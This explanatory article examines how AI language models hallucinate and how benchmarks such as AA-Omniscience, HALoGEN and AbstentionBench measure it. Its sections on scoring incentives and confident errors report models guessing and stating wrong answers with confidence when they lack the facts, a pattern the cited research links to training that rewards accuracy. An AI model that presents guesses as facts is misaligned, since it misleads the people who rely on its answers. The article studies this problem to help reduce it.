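GPT-5 was 21 points behind Gemini from memory but six points behind with search, so a good search tool can make up for much of what a model doesn't know. However, the difference between the first two columns doesn't measure the benefit of search, because the two tests use different questions. According to The Decoder, the search questions deal with topics missing from the training data or with very specific details. Models would probably do worse on them from memory than on the closed-book questions, so the table probably understates how much search helps.

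Search skills have also improved faster than memory. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the search test and 35% fewer on the memory test. Given the new scores, the older model must have scored about 64% on both. Hacks/Hackers points out that Google built the benchmark and that its own model ranked first, though Google keeps some of the questions private so that developers can't train models on them.

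The document test requires a full answer based only on a long document, and even true outside information counts against the model. These requirements may help explain why the best score at launch was only about 74%, even though the model was given the source and didn't need to find it.

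## Are some subjects worse than others?

The hallucination rates given so far for medicine, law, chemistry and code came from different tests, so they can't show which subject is hardest for models. Comparing subjects requires one test that covers several of them in the same way, such as AA-Omniscience, the closed-book benchmark by Jackson and colleagues.

AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. These fields accounted for 44% of US wages in 2024. Models answer from memory and are allowed to decline questions.

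A model with web search still relies on memory to choose its search terms. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question about "MCP", short for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model with no memory of the protocol might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead and find nothing useful.

### How the questions are made

People wrote the questions in SimpleQA. For AA-Omniscience, GPT-5 writes, filters and revises the questions, and people only review and validate them. GPT-5 bases them on authoritative publications, such as official software documentation, and uses the latest versions where possible. Each question must have one short, exact answer, such as a name, date or number.

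The filters remove questions that are too similar to others, and they also catch three other problems.

The first is ambiguity. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many correct answers, so the revised question asks for the case that the Privy Council, a British court of appeal, decided in 2020. A question about a copper mine's output could not be fixed and was dropped.

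The filter removes questions that test knowledge of a document rather than its subject. For example, it removed a question GPT-5 wrote about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, which no programmer needs to know. The rule is looser in fields such as law, where a question may refer to a particular section of a statute because lawyers need to know such sections.

Finally, a question can be too easy. Jackson and colleagues tested the questions on models from many laboratories and used the results to make sure the final set was hard enough. This makes the test useful for comparing models, but it makes subjects harder to compare.

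The instructions ask for only the answer and say that admitting ignorance is better than answering incorrectly. A judge model then assigns one of the four grades described earlier. The grading is strict about version numbers, so if the correct answer is version 1.5.0 of the software library NumPy, "1.5" counts as incorrect. It is more generous to models that express doubt. One model wrote that it did not know who first proposed a philosophical thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The correct answer was Ginet, and the response counted as not attempted.

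### The index

The benchmark's headline score combines knowledge and restraint:

*Index* = 100 × (*c* − *i*) ÷ (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

In this formula, *c* is the number of correct answers, *i* the number of incorrect ones, *p* the number of partially correct ones, and *a* the number of questions on which the model abstained. The denominator is the total number of questions. A correct answer adds one point, an incorrect one subtracts one, and partially correct answers and abstentions count as zero. The index runs from −100, when every answer is wrong, to 100, when every answer is right.

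The same number can be calculated from a model's accuracy (the share of all questions it answered correctly) and its guessing rate:

*Index* = accuracy − guessing rate × (100 − accuracy)

At launch, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8. It answered 36% of the questions correctly, slightly fewer than GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, but it was much less likely to guess when it lacked the answer. GPT-5's many wrong guesses gave it an index of about −10. A program that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness of the index. The most cautious model still attempted 42% of the questions.

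Scores on the same questions then rose quickly. In a later version of Jackson and colleagues' results page, GPT-6 Astra leads with an index of 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 67%.

By that time, several leading models had almost the same index for very different reasons. In the next table, the figures for Claude Fable 5.1 come from that page, and those for the other two models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The numbers marked "about" are calculated from the others and may be off by a point or two because the published figures are rounded.

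| Model | Correct | Guessing rate | Wrong, of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 15% | about 8% | 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra (maximum effort) | 63% | 51% | about 19% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 67% | about 73% | about 24% | 43 |

For Gemini, the calculation is 50 − 0.15 × 50 = 42.5. Per hundred questions, Claude Fable 5.1 gave 17 more correct answers than Gemini but also about 16 more wrong ones, so the two differences nearly cancel out.

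They cancel only because the index gives a wrong answer the same weight as a right one. If it deducted two points for a wrong answer, Gemini would score about 35 and Claude about 19. If it deducted half a point, as Jackson and colleagues suggest for a future version, Claude would lead by about 55 to 46. A pharmacist who can't easily check a dose should prefer the first weighting, and a quiz team the second. Because the right weighting depends on the use, anyone who uses the index should also look at the accuracy and the guessing rate.

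A low guessing rate alone does not make a model a useful source of facts either. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the original questions, at 1%. A model that knows little and declines to answer nearly every question rarely misleads anyone, but it also provides few facts.

### What changed in version 1.1

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with the smaller one mentioned earlier. According to its methodology page, the firm also corrected questions that were ambiguous or contained errors. GPT-5.6 Luna now grades the answers instead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the index is called the "Net Score".

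Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* explains that most models score lower on the new version because the questions are harder, so a drop between versions doesn't mean that a model got worse. Grading changes can also affect scores. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated several of its tests in August, including AA-Omniscience, more robust grading raised scores slightly.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads version 1.1 with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. So it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly, which implies a guessing rate of about 57%. Its predecessor had an accuracy of 67% on the old questions. The two accuracies aren't directly comparable, but the new set is harder for most models, so the improvement is probably real.

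Gemini 4 Argon's guessing rate on the new version is 4%, the same as Gemini 4 Carbon's at medium effort. The guessing rate applies only to the questions a model didn't get right, so at most 4% of all Argon's answers can be wrong, whatever its accuracy. Argon's rate was 15% in September, but the questions and the judge model have both changed since then, so the drop doesn't show that Argon became more careful.

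The firm's general ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, also uses the separate figures. It gives AA-Omniscience a weight of 15%, with 10 points for accuracy and 5 for avoiding wrong guesses, so two models with equal net scores can get different credit.

### Which models lead in which fields

At launch, models from three laboratories led in the six fields:

| Field | Leading model in November 2025 | Laboratory |
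|---|---|---|
| Law | Claude 4.1 Opus | Anthropic |
| Software engineering | Claude 4.1 Opus | Anthropic |
| Humanities and social sciences | Claude 4.1 Opus | Anthropic |
| Business | GPT-5.1 | OpenAI |
| Health | Grok 4 | xAI |
| Science, engineering and mathematics | Grok 4 | xAI |

Some weaker models ranked higher in particular fields than they did overall. Grok 4 Fast, for example, came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues conclude that people should choose a model by its results in their own field rather than its overall rank. That is sensible advice, but newer models have since overtaken those in the table and may not show the same pattern. The best overall index on the original questions rose from 4.8 to 44 in less than a year, so a difference of a few points between two fields in 2025 is weak evidence about today's models.

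Comparing current models by field is also harder because Claude Fable 5 passes some questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that this happened on 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, attributes this to Anthropic's protective policies. Across all of Artificial Analysis's tests, most of the questions passed on were about science, and the firm counted the older model's answers as part of Fable 5's score.

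The effect on a single field could be large. If the six fields were of equal size and all the questions passed to Opus 4.8 were in science, that model would have answered more than half of the science questions. The true share is probably lower, but Fable 5's science result combines answers from two models, while its results in other fields come mostly from its own. Another testing company, Vals AI, published two sets of scores for its benchmarks, one that includes the older model's answers and one that counts every refusal as a failure. A benchmark like AA-Omniscience would need a third way of scoring, because it treats a refusal as an abstention rather than an error.

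### Why the scores don't rank the subjects

A model whose score looks lower in law than in health on the benchmark's chart doesn't necessarily know less about law, for three reasons.

The chart shows scores *normalised* within each field, so the best model in each field is green and the worst is red, with the others in between. This means the colours can be used to compare models within a field, but not to compare fields. For example, if scores ranged from −40 to 10 in law and from −10 to 50 in health, a model with 10 in law and 40 in health would look greener in law, where it is the best model, even though its health score is 30 points higher.

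Unnormalised scores would not solve the problem, because of the difficulty filter. In a made-up example, GPT-5 writes 1,000 questions each in law and health, and a model can answer 900 of the law questions and 600 of the health questions. The filter then removes the questions that are easy for most models.

| | Law | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Questions written | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Answered correctly before the filter | 900 (90%) | 600 (60%) |
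| Easy questions removed | 850 | 300 |
| Questions left | 150 | 700 |
| Answered correctly after the filter | 50 (33%) | 300 (43%) |

The model can answer far more of the law questions, yet its score in law is ten points lower. The filter leaves the hard questions in each field, and these can be just as hard, or harder, in a field that models have learned well. Removing easy questions for version 1.1 may have had the same effect.

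The third reason is that the questions ask for different kinds of fact. One example in the judge model's instructions asks which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, an Arkansas case from 1963. Very few lawyers would know this without reading the case. A health question asks how many arteries cross the pelvic brim to enter the lesser pelvis in adult males, which medical students learn from textbooks. The strict rule on version numbers also applies to section numbers, so a model that gives the right law but the wrong section gets no credit. This rule affects software and law more than the humanities.

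The sources also introduce bias. All the questions are in English, and many come from American and British publications. This matters more for law than for anatomy, which is the same everywhere, because a model's knowledge of American law is no guide to its knowledge of Brazilian law.

Other tests that cover several fields have similar problems. In HalluHard, for example, the gap between medicine and law may reflect the sources of the questions as much as the subjects themselves.

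### Nine kinds of task in HALoGEN

*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) compares types of task as well as subjects. The researchers gave 14 models prompts from a set of 10,923 in nine domains and checked about 150,000 answers. As in FActScore, a program splits each answer into small units and checks them separately, but the source of evidence depends on the domain. For example, the program checks whether the software packages imported in code exist, and it looks up scientific references in a database of papers.

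The model should give an answer in six of the domains: code, biographies, summaries, simplified texts, and two sets of questions that require a yes/no answer or a number, along with reasons. In the other three, it should decline or point out a problem, because it is asked for something that doesn't exist. One domain has questions about a meeting between two historical figures who were never alive at the same time, another has requests for references that support a false claim, and the third has requests for lists with more items than there are.

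Hallucination rates varied widely between domains, and in some domains even the best models hallucinated as many as 86% of the checked units. The tasks also varied, so these differences can't be attributed to subject alone. Summarising a supplied text is much easier than recalling a reference, and an answer to a prompt about a meeting that could not have happened can't be partly correct. The models are also old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

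The classification of errors has aged better. Ravichander and colleagues searched large collections of web text, of the kind used to train models, for the origin of some hallucinations, and distinguished three types:

- **Type A:** the correct fact was in the training data, but the model gave a wrong one.
- **Type B:** the training data contained the false statement, or a true one that the model took out of context.
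- **Type C:** the training data contained neither, so the model made the statement up.

The mixture varied with the task. Many of the invented software package names appeared in the training data, for example as the name of a file in somebody's private project. But when models named the wrong university for a US senator, the right one was often in the data. Cleaner training data could help with the package errors but not the senator errors, so two subjects with the same hallucination rate may need different remedies.

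HALoGEN also found that larger models generally hallucinated less than smaller ones from the same family on tasks that called for an answer, but it found no such trend on tasks where the models should have declined.

AA-Omniscience shows much the same thing. Among models whose size is public, larger ones answered more questions correctly but did not consistently guess less. Llama 3.1 405B scored higher on the index than larger versions of Kimi K2 because it guessed only 51% of the time, among the lowest rates at the time. NVIDIA's 9-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano did better than some models of comparable or greater size. The two benchmarks use very different tasks, which makes their agreement more convincing. Larger models store more facts in every field but don't automatically get better at recognising which facts they lack.

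### What a fair comparison would need

"Which subject is worst?" can mean two things, and each needs a different set of questions.

A hospital or law firm wants to know how often a model will mislead its staff. To measure this, researchers would have to take a random sample of the questions doctors and lawyers ask, without removing the easy ones. If models then got 2% of the medical questions and 6% of the legal ones wrong, law would be the riskier field in practice, even if the only reason was that lawyers ask about more obscure topics.

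To test instead whether models are worse at law itself, a researcher would need questions that are equally obscure in law and the comparison field. The researcher could match them by how often each fact appears in a large collection of web text. The questions would also need the same form of answer, because a case name, a dose and a section number are not equally easy to get almost right.

Experts' scores could serve as a baseline in both cases. If lawyers correctly answered 30% of the law questions from memory and doctors correctly answered 60% of the health questions, a model that scored 40% on both would do better than the lawyers but worse than the doctors. The chemists who took the ChemExplain test provided a baseline for their subject, but comparing fields would require a group of experts in each one.

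The results should also include the number of correct, partially correct, wrong and declined answers for each field, and the number of questions the filters removed. These counts would show whether a low score comes from missing knowledge or rash guessing, which can't be determined from a single index.

Finally, each field needs enough questions. Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience has about 500 per field on average and about 70 per topic. For a model that gets half of them right, the margin of error is roughly 4 percentage points for a field and 12 for a topic, so most differences between single topics, such as taxation and public policy, would be too small to trust. Jackson and colleagues consider the 600 questions they first made public too few for results by field.

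## Why do models guess instead of saying that they do not know?

Fan and colleagues came close to a fair comparison between fields in a small experiment separate from HalluHard's conversations. They wrote 350 short questions about the arts, research, history, geography and science.

In the arts and research, 50 questions per field were about *niche* items, meaning works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Another 50 per field were about *fabricated* items, which do not exist. Both sets used the same question templates.

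| Field | Niche item | Fabricated item |
|---|---|---|
| Arts | The dimensions of "Surface 6" by Abir Karmakar | The gallery that represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by Aisha K. Belmonte |
| Research | The DOI of a paper on Covid-19 plasma donors that has six citations | The authors of "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials" |

The remaining 150 questions, 50 in each of the other three fields, were about things that are made up or extremely obscure, such as the height of Mount Everbriar.

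Models were more likely to guess about niche items than fabricated ones, which they more often declined to answer about. The subject area made little difference. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented name doesn't appear in the training text, so the model has no basis for an answer. A real but obscure painting may be mentioned a few times, which can make an answer seem possible without providing enough information to get it right.

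HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark by Bang and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. It defines hallucination as a conflict with the training data. Because outsiders can't inspect that data, its tasks use Wikipedia articles that most models have probably been trained on. According to Fan and colleagues, HalluLens also tested models on invented entities and found that they could recognise that these did not exist. However, the older models in Dahl and colleagues' legal study often accepted another kind of false premise, mistaken assumptions about real law.

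The experiment has only 50 questions per group, so the margin of error can reach 14 percentage points, and it can rule out only large differences between subjects. Some of the invented names, such as Everbriar for a mountain, may also sound made up. Most importantly, the experiment compares obscure things with nonexistent ones and includes no famous ones. The evidence that models do better on famous things comes from elsewhere, such as the lower scores in WildHallucinations for things without a Wikipedia page. Together, the results suggest that guessing is most common for things that are real but obscure, when a model has learned the name but not the fact.

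### Why training produces guesses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation, with birthdays as the main example. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Their argument is about the *base model*, which has completed only the first stage of training, where it learns to imitate a huge collection of text. They conclude that the model will make errors even if every statement in this text is true.

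It starts with an easier task, which is to sort statements into valid and invalid ones. Anyone with a language model can use it for this by checking whether it gives a statement a probability above some threshold. If the model wrote only valid statements and matched its training text well, this method would sort almost perfectly. So where sorting is hard, writing must produce errors too. Roughly:

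*Share of output that is wrong* ≥ 2 × *share of statements sorted wrongly*

Correct spellings are easy to tell from incorrect ones because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays have no such patterns, so a model can learn a physicist's birth date only if it was in the training text. Nothing about the physicist's name or career indicates 4 April rather than 5 April.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many birthdays are missing from the training text using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species seen only once. The chance that the next bird will be a new species is then about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday is mentioned only once, about 20% of similar questions will be about people whose birthday is never mentioned.

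The number of facts seen once therefore indicates how many facts the model has missed. The model may remember some of the facts it saw once. If a birthday is missing, though, it has 365 dates to choose from and no reason to prefer any of them. The training text usually gives a date when it mentions a birthday, so a model that imitates the text also gives a date, which is nearly always wrong.

The full result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

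*Error rate* ≥ *s* − 2 ÷ *w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*) ÷ √*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, *w* is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), and *N* is the number of training examples. If *s* is 20% and there are a billion examples, the two middle terms each subtract about half a percentage point, leaving an error rate of at least about 19% before the last term is subtracted. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone subtracts about 90 percentage points, so the formula no longer guarantees any errors.

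The last term, *δ*, measures poor *calibration*, a mismatch between the probabilities a model gives to outcomes and how often those outcomes occur. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary training pushes *δ* towards zero, because if *δ* were large, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would make it imitate the text better. A base model could avoid these errors only by being badly calibrated. For example, a program that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it imitates human writing very badly.

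Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) contained an earlier version of this result that did not include questions or the option to abstain. Neither version means that every AI system has to hallucinate, since a program with a fixed database of answers and a calculator could decline to answer anything else and never invent a fact.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

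Developers train the base model further to make it a useful assistant, and at this stage they could teach it to decline when it does not know the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but an answer that admits not knowing may still score lower than a fair answer with invented details.

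The effect of a scoring rule is easy to calculate. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *k* points and an abstention earns 0. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being correct, its expected score is:

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

Answering pays only if this is above zero, so *p* must be greater than *k*(1 − *p*). Adding *kp* to both sides gives *p*(1 + *k*) > *k*, and therefore:

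*p* > *k* ÷ (1 + *k*)

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score for a random birthday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.60 | +0.003 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.20 | −0.99 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | −2.99 |

If a benchmark doesn't penalize wrong answers, even guessing a random birthday has a slightly higher expected score than admitting ignorance. A developer who picks the most accurate version of a model will therefore tend to pick one that guesses. The AA-Omniscience index uses a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, so a model that is 60% sure still raises its expected score by answering.

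Kalai and colleagues propose that testers state the threshold in the question, telling the model to answer only if it is more than, for example, 75% confident, and giving the matching penalty for a wrong answer. (Their paper lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but their formula gives 3.) They want this in the mainstream tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, because a few specialised hallucination tests can't outweigh all the others that reward guessing.

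One objection is that any penalty for wrong answers is arbitrary, since no single number suits both a wrong dose and a less harmful mistake in a pub quiz. Kalai and colleagues accept this, but reply that a stated confidence threshold is at least fair. A good model would answer more questions at a threshold of 50% than at 90%, and testers could check whether its errors fall as the threshold rises. Some evidence already suggests that models respond to such instructions. When Epoch AI told models that errors carried no penalty, they almost stopped abstaining on its version of SimpleQA.

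Even with web search, which some argue solves the problem, a model sometimes can't find an answer. A test with no penalty for wrong answers then still rewards guessing.

The objection that developers don't have to follow the incentives is harder to answer. The leading models all compete on accuracy, yet their guessing rates on AA-Omniscience range from 4% to more than half, a difference that scoring can't explain. Kalai and colleagues support this part of their case with the review of benchmarks, not with an experiment that trains the same model under different scoring rules. The incentive is real, but we don't know how much of today's guessing it causes.

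The threshold also works only if the model's confidence reliably indicates whether it is right. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, a kind of training based on rewards, but less closely afterwards. A model that is 95% confident in a false answer will give it under any of the penalties in the table.

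### Does reasoning help models to abstain?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should not answer outright. The questions may have no known answer, rest on a false premise, leave out necessary information, depend on personal opinion or be out of date. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which this training focuses on.

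One likely reason models guess is the way their answers are scored. Developers often train reasoning models on problems with a known solution and reward them when the final answer is correct. If a wrong answer and an abstention both earn nothing, there is no penalty for guessing, and the model learns to always answer.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) adds that reasoning models often have some internal indication that a problem can't be solved, but fail to explicitly refuse to answer. If so, to abstain they need only training that makes them act on that indication, not more knowledge.

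On Fan and colleagues' short questions, GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more often with reasoning than without it, especially on niche items, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less often with reasoning. Fan and colleagues think that effective reasoning makes a model more aware of the limits of its knowledge.

The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Kirichenko and colleagues tested models from before GPT-5.2, and their 24% is an average that could hide exceptions. The questions also test different skills, such as recognising that one has forgotten the size of a painting and noticing that a mathematics problem lacks a number. In OpenAI's test with missing images, for instance, GPT-5.2's reasoning version often failed to point out that an image was missing.

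Whether a model guesses also depends on the form of the task. Models abstained much more on these short questions than in HalluHard's long answers. A model asked for a detailed explanation with citations may include guesses that it would have withheld if asked for a single fact.

### Errors on facts that the model knows

Rare facts don't explain every error. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. A model receives a word in pieces such as "EEP" rather than as single letters, which makes the letters harder to count. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

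A model can also give the wrong answer when it has learned the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. In the paper's simplest example, the model must say whether a physicist who made major contributions but did *not* formulate special relativity is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. It may choose Einstein despite the "not" because he is so strongly associated with relativity.

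The researchers also asked about the decisive fact separately for each scientist, to check whether a model that chose the wrong person had answered both questions correctly. All the models worked without web search.

| Model | Wrong overall | Wrong when both separate answers were right | Wrong when at least one was not | Share of errors made despite both right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 23.9% | 19.0% | 39.7% | 60.7% |
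| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 6.2% | 2.6% | 28.9% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.2% | 34.5% | 41.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 10.6% | 6.0% | 27.9% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 2.5% | 2.0% | 19.1% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 3.2% | 2.6% | 27.3% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 11.8% | 7.9% | 34.5% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 10.3% | 6.3% | 37.2% | 53.0% |

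In six of the eight rows, most errors happened even though the model had answered both separate questions correctly. Gemini's figure in the last column is high only because it answered both correctly for about 97% of the pairs, which left few other pairs it could get wrong. The third and fourth columns are more useful because they show that knowledge still matters a great deal. Every model did worse when it had missed at least one fact, in one case by a factor of 11.

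When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight configurations made no errors and the worst was wrong 3.4% of the time. The models could compare the two people well when given the facts, but had trouble recalling the right fact when they needed it.

Hu and colleagues attribute this to competing associations. If the training text links one candidate answer to the description far more often than the other, that link can outweigh the fact that rules the candidate out. Their mathematical model supports this explanation, but it assumes that the prompt doesn't change the balance between the two candidates, which is close to assuming the conclusion. They also couldn't check how often each association occurs, because they had no access to the language models' training data.

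Fame did not explain the errors well. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, but every model made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. Error rates were also lower when at least one of the two scientists was extremely famous. Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to specific links, such as one between a person and a prize, rather than to fame in general. The results also fit the idea that models know more about famous people and so can rule them out more easily.

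The models had to pick one of the two names, so this test can't show whether they would have abstained. Gemini helped write the questions, which may have given it an advantage.

Hu and colleagues' second test has 500 questions about everyday choices, and each prompt contains all the information needed to answer. In their motivating example, a car wash is 50 metres away and the user asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. Error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. Fan and colleagues would probably class these errors as faulty reasoning instead of hallucination, but they resemble the errors about scientists because the models answer from a familiar association and overlook the detail that matters.

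### Confident mistakes

A model's confidence could still help users spot such errors if it were lower when the model was wrong. Hu and colleagues tested this on the scientist questions with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They measured how well several detection methods separate right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Methods based on the model's uncertainty scored between 0.53 and 0.58. A checker with access to the full profiles reached 0.99, so outside evidence is far better than the model's uncertainty at detecting this kind of error.

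*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorts hallucinations by whether the model knows the right answer and how certain it is of the wrong one. The researchers tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on trivia questions, such as what the national animal of Greenland is. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it consistently answered a direct question correctly. They then asked the question in other ways that should not change the answer, and looked for cases where the model got it wrong.

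To check that these models had the knowledge, the researchers used *steering*, which alters a model's internal activity while it answers. Steering can only bring out facts that the model has stored. It reduced errors on known facts by up to 22%, compared with less than 8% on unknown ones.

Models made confident errors that contradicted their own knowledge in 9% to 43% of cases. Some methods for reducing hallucinations worked well on average but did disproportionately badly on these errors. The percentages don't carry over to current chatbots, because the models tested are small and old and any answer that differed from the dataset's counted as a hallucination. The finding still weakens the case for relying on penalties alone. A penalty makes a model withhold an answer when it is unsure, but the models were confident when they made these errors.

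### Easy questions, asked again and again

If rarity were the only problem, the best models of late 2026 should have no trouble with questions that need no special knowledge. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, tested this with 544 simple tasks, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The tasks come in 136 groups of four close variants, and 58% include an image. Each model tried every task six times, without tools.

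The researchers used these attempts to estimate how often a model would give 16 correct answers in a row, four to each of the four variants in a group.

| Model | Right on a single attempt | Right at least once in four attempts | All 16 answers in a group right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 73.7% |
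| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 18.6% |

Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely lack the necessary ability, because they got at least one answer right in almost every group. But each group's 16 answers cover four different tasks, so one right answer is a very low bar. Extra attempts at the same task barely helped GPT-6.2 Astra, so it must have failed every attempt at nearly all the tasks it had trouble with. Flash-Lite gained 15 points from extra attempts and was much less consistent. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the last column came from tasks that a model always failed and the other half from answers that changed between attempts.

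These scores don't estimate how often models fail at simple tasks in everyday use, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one earlier model had failed. When people tried the original task from each group without tools, they got 91% right, even though the researchers had already removed the tasks that people found hard.

A judge model attributed 73% of the wrong answers to misreading an image, for example by miscounting objects that partly hide each other, so most of the errors weren't hallucinations in the usual sense. More reasoning did little to reduce these errors. Gemini 4 Carbon's reliability on the groups of mathematical and rule-following tasks rose from 55% at low effort to 98% at high effort, but only from 67% to 70% on visual tasks.

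Another 8% of the wrong answers are closer to the errors that Hu and colleagues studied. In these, the model either gave the textbook solution to a well-known riddle although the question had changed a key detail, or accepted a false premise. Rarity may play a part here too, because the standard riddle appears many times in the training data and the altered one perhaps never. But these errors come from overlooking the wording rather than from lacking a fact that the model could look up.

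Only 4% of the models' wrong answers avoided a definite reply. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the failures that the judge examined, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. A second judge found less hedging overall but the same order among the companies. Kelly and colleagues did not measure how often the models hedge when they are right, so it isn't clear whether users should treat hedging as a sign that an answer is wrong.

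## How far can the scores be trusted?

Most hallucination rates depend on a judge model, so the judge's mistakes affect the score. When two judge models assessed the same wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test of simple tasks, one counted more hedging than the other.

### How accurate is HalluHard's judge?

Fan and colleagues tested their judge on ten answers to research questions. Two postgraduate students separately picked out the claims and checked each one. The first row of the table shows how often the students agreed with each other, and the other rows show how often each automatic judge matched their consensus.

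| Compared | Is the reference correct? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The two students | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge and the consensus | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search and the consensus | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE and the consensus | 94.0% | 81.8% |

Most disagreements about whether a source supported a claim were about how strictly to judge. One claim cited a 2006 book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for the advice to ask struggling physics students questions such as "What principle applies here?" HalluHard's judge rejected the claim because the book does not contain those questions. The OpenAI model and the student graders accepted it as a fair application of Dweck's ideas. The student graders also disagreed with each other in this way on other claims, so any hallucination rate depends partly on how literally the grader reads.

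The sample was also small, at about 120 claims. The usual 95% margin of error is:

*Margin* = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *N*)

With *p* at 87.9% and *N* at 120, the margin is about 6 percentage points, so the judge's true agreement rate could be anywhere from 82% to 94%. The judge leads SAFE by about seven claims and the OpenAI model by about four. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this formula makes the margin too narrow for small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval, which they recommend instead, gives 81% to 93% here.

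Both formulas assume that the claims are independent, but these came from only ten answers, with about 12 claims each. If the judge fails to open one PDF, it may get several claims in the same answer wrong. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a standard correction from survey research:

*Design effect* = 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1)

Here *m* is the average number of claims per answer, and *ρ* measures how strongly the results within an answer are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The margin is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. If *ρ* is 0.1, the margin of 6 points becomes about 8, and if *ρ* is 0.3, it becomes 12. Nobody knows the true value of *ρ* for these ten answers. Miller (2024) found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that allowing for the grouping tripled the margin on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

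In a second check, one person reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions on legal claims and agreed with 94% of those about references and 86% of those about support. The similar result is reassuring, but a reviewer who sees the verdict first may be more likely to agree with it.

Grouping affects the models' own scores too. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on HalluHard's legal questions was 28.8% with low reasoning effort and 33.5% with medium effort. If all the claims were independent, the margin of error on this 4.7-point difference would be 3.4 points, and the difference would look real. With about 15 claims per conversation and a *ρ* of 0.1, the margin is just over 5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question, which usually narrows the margin because models tend to do badly on the same questions.

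### What judge errors do to a rate

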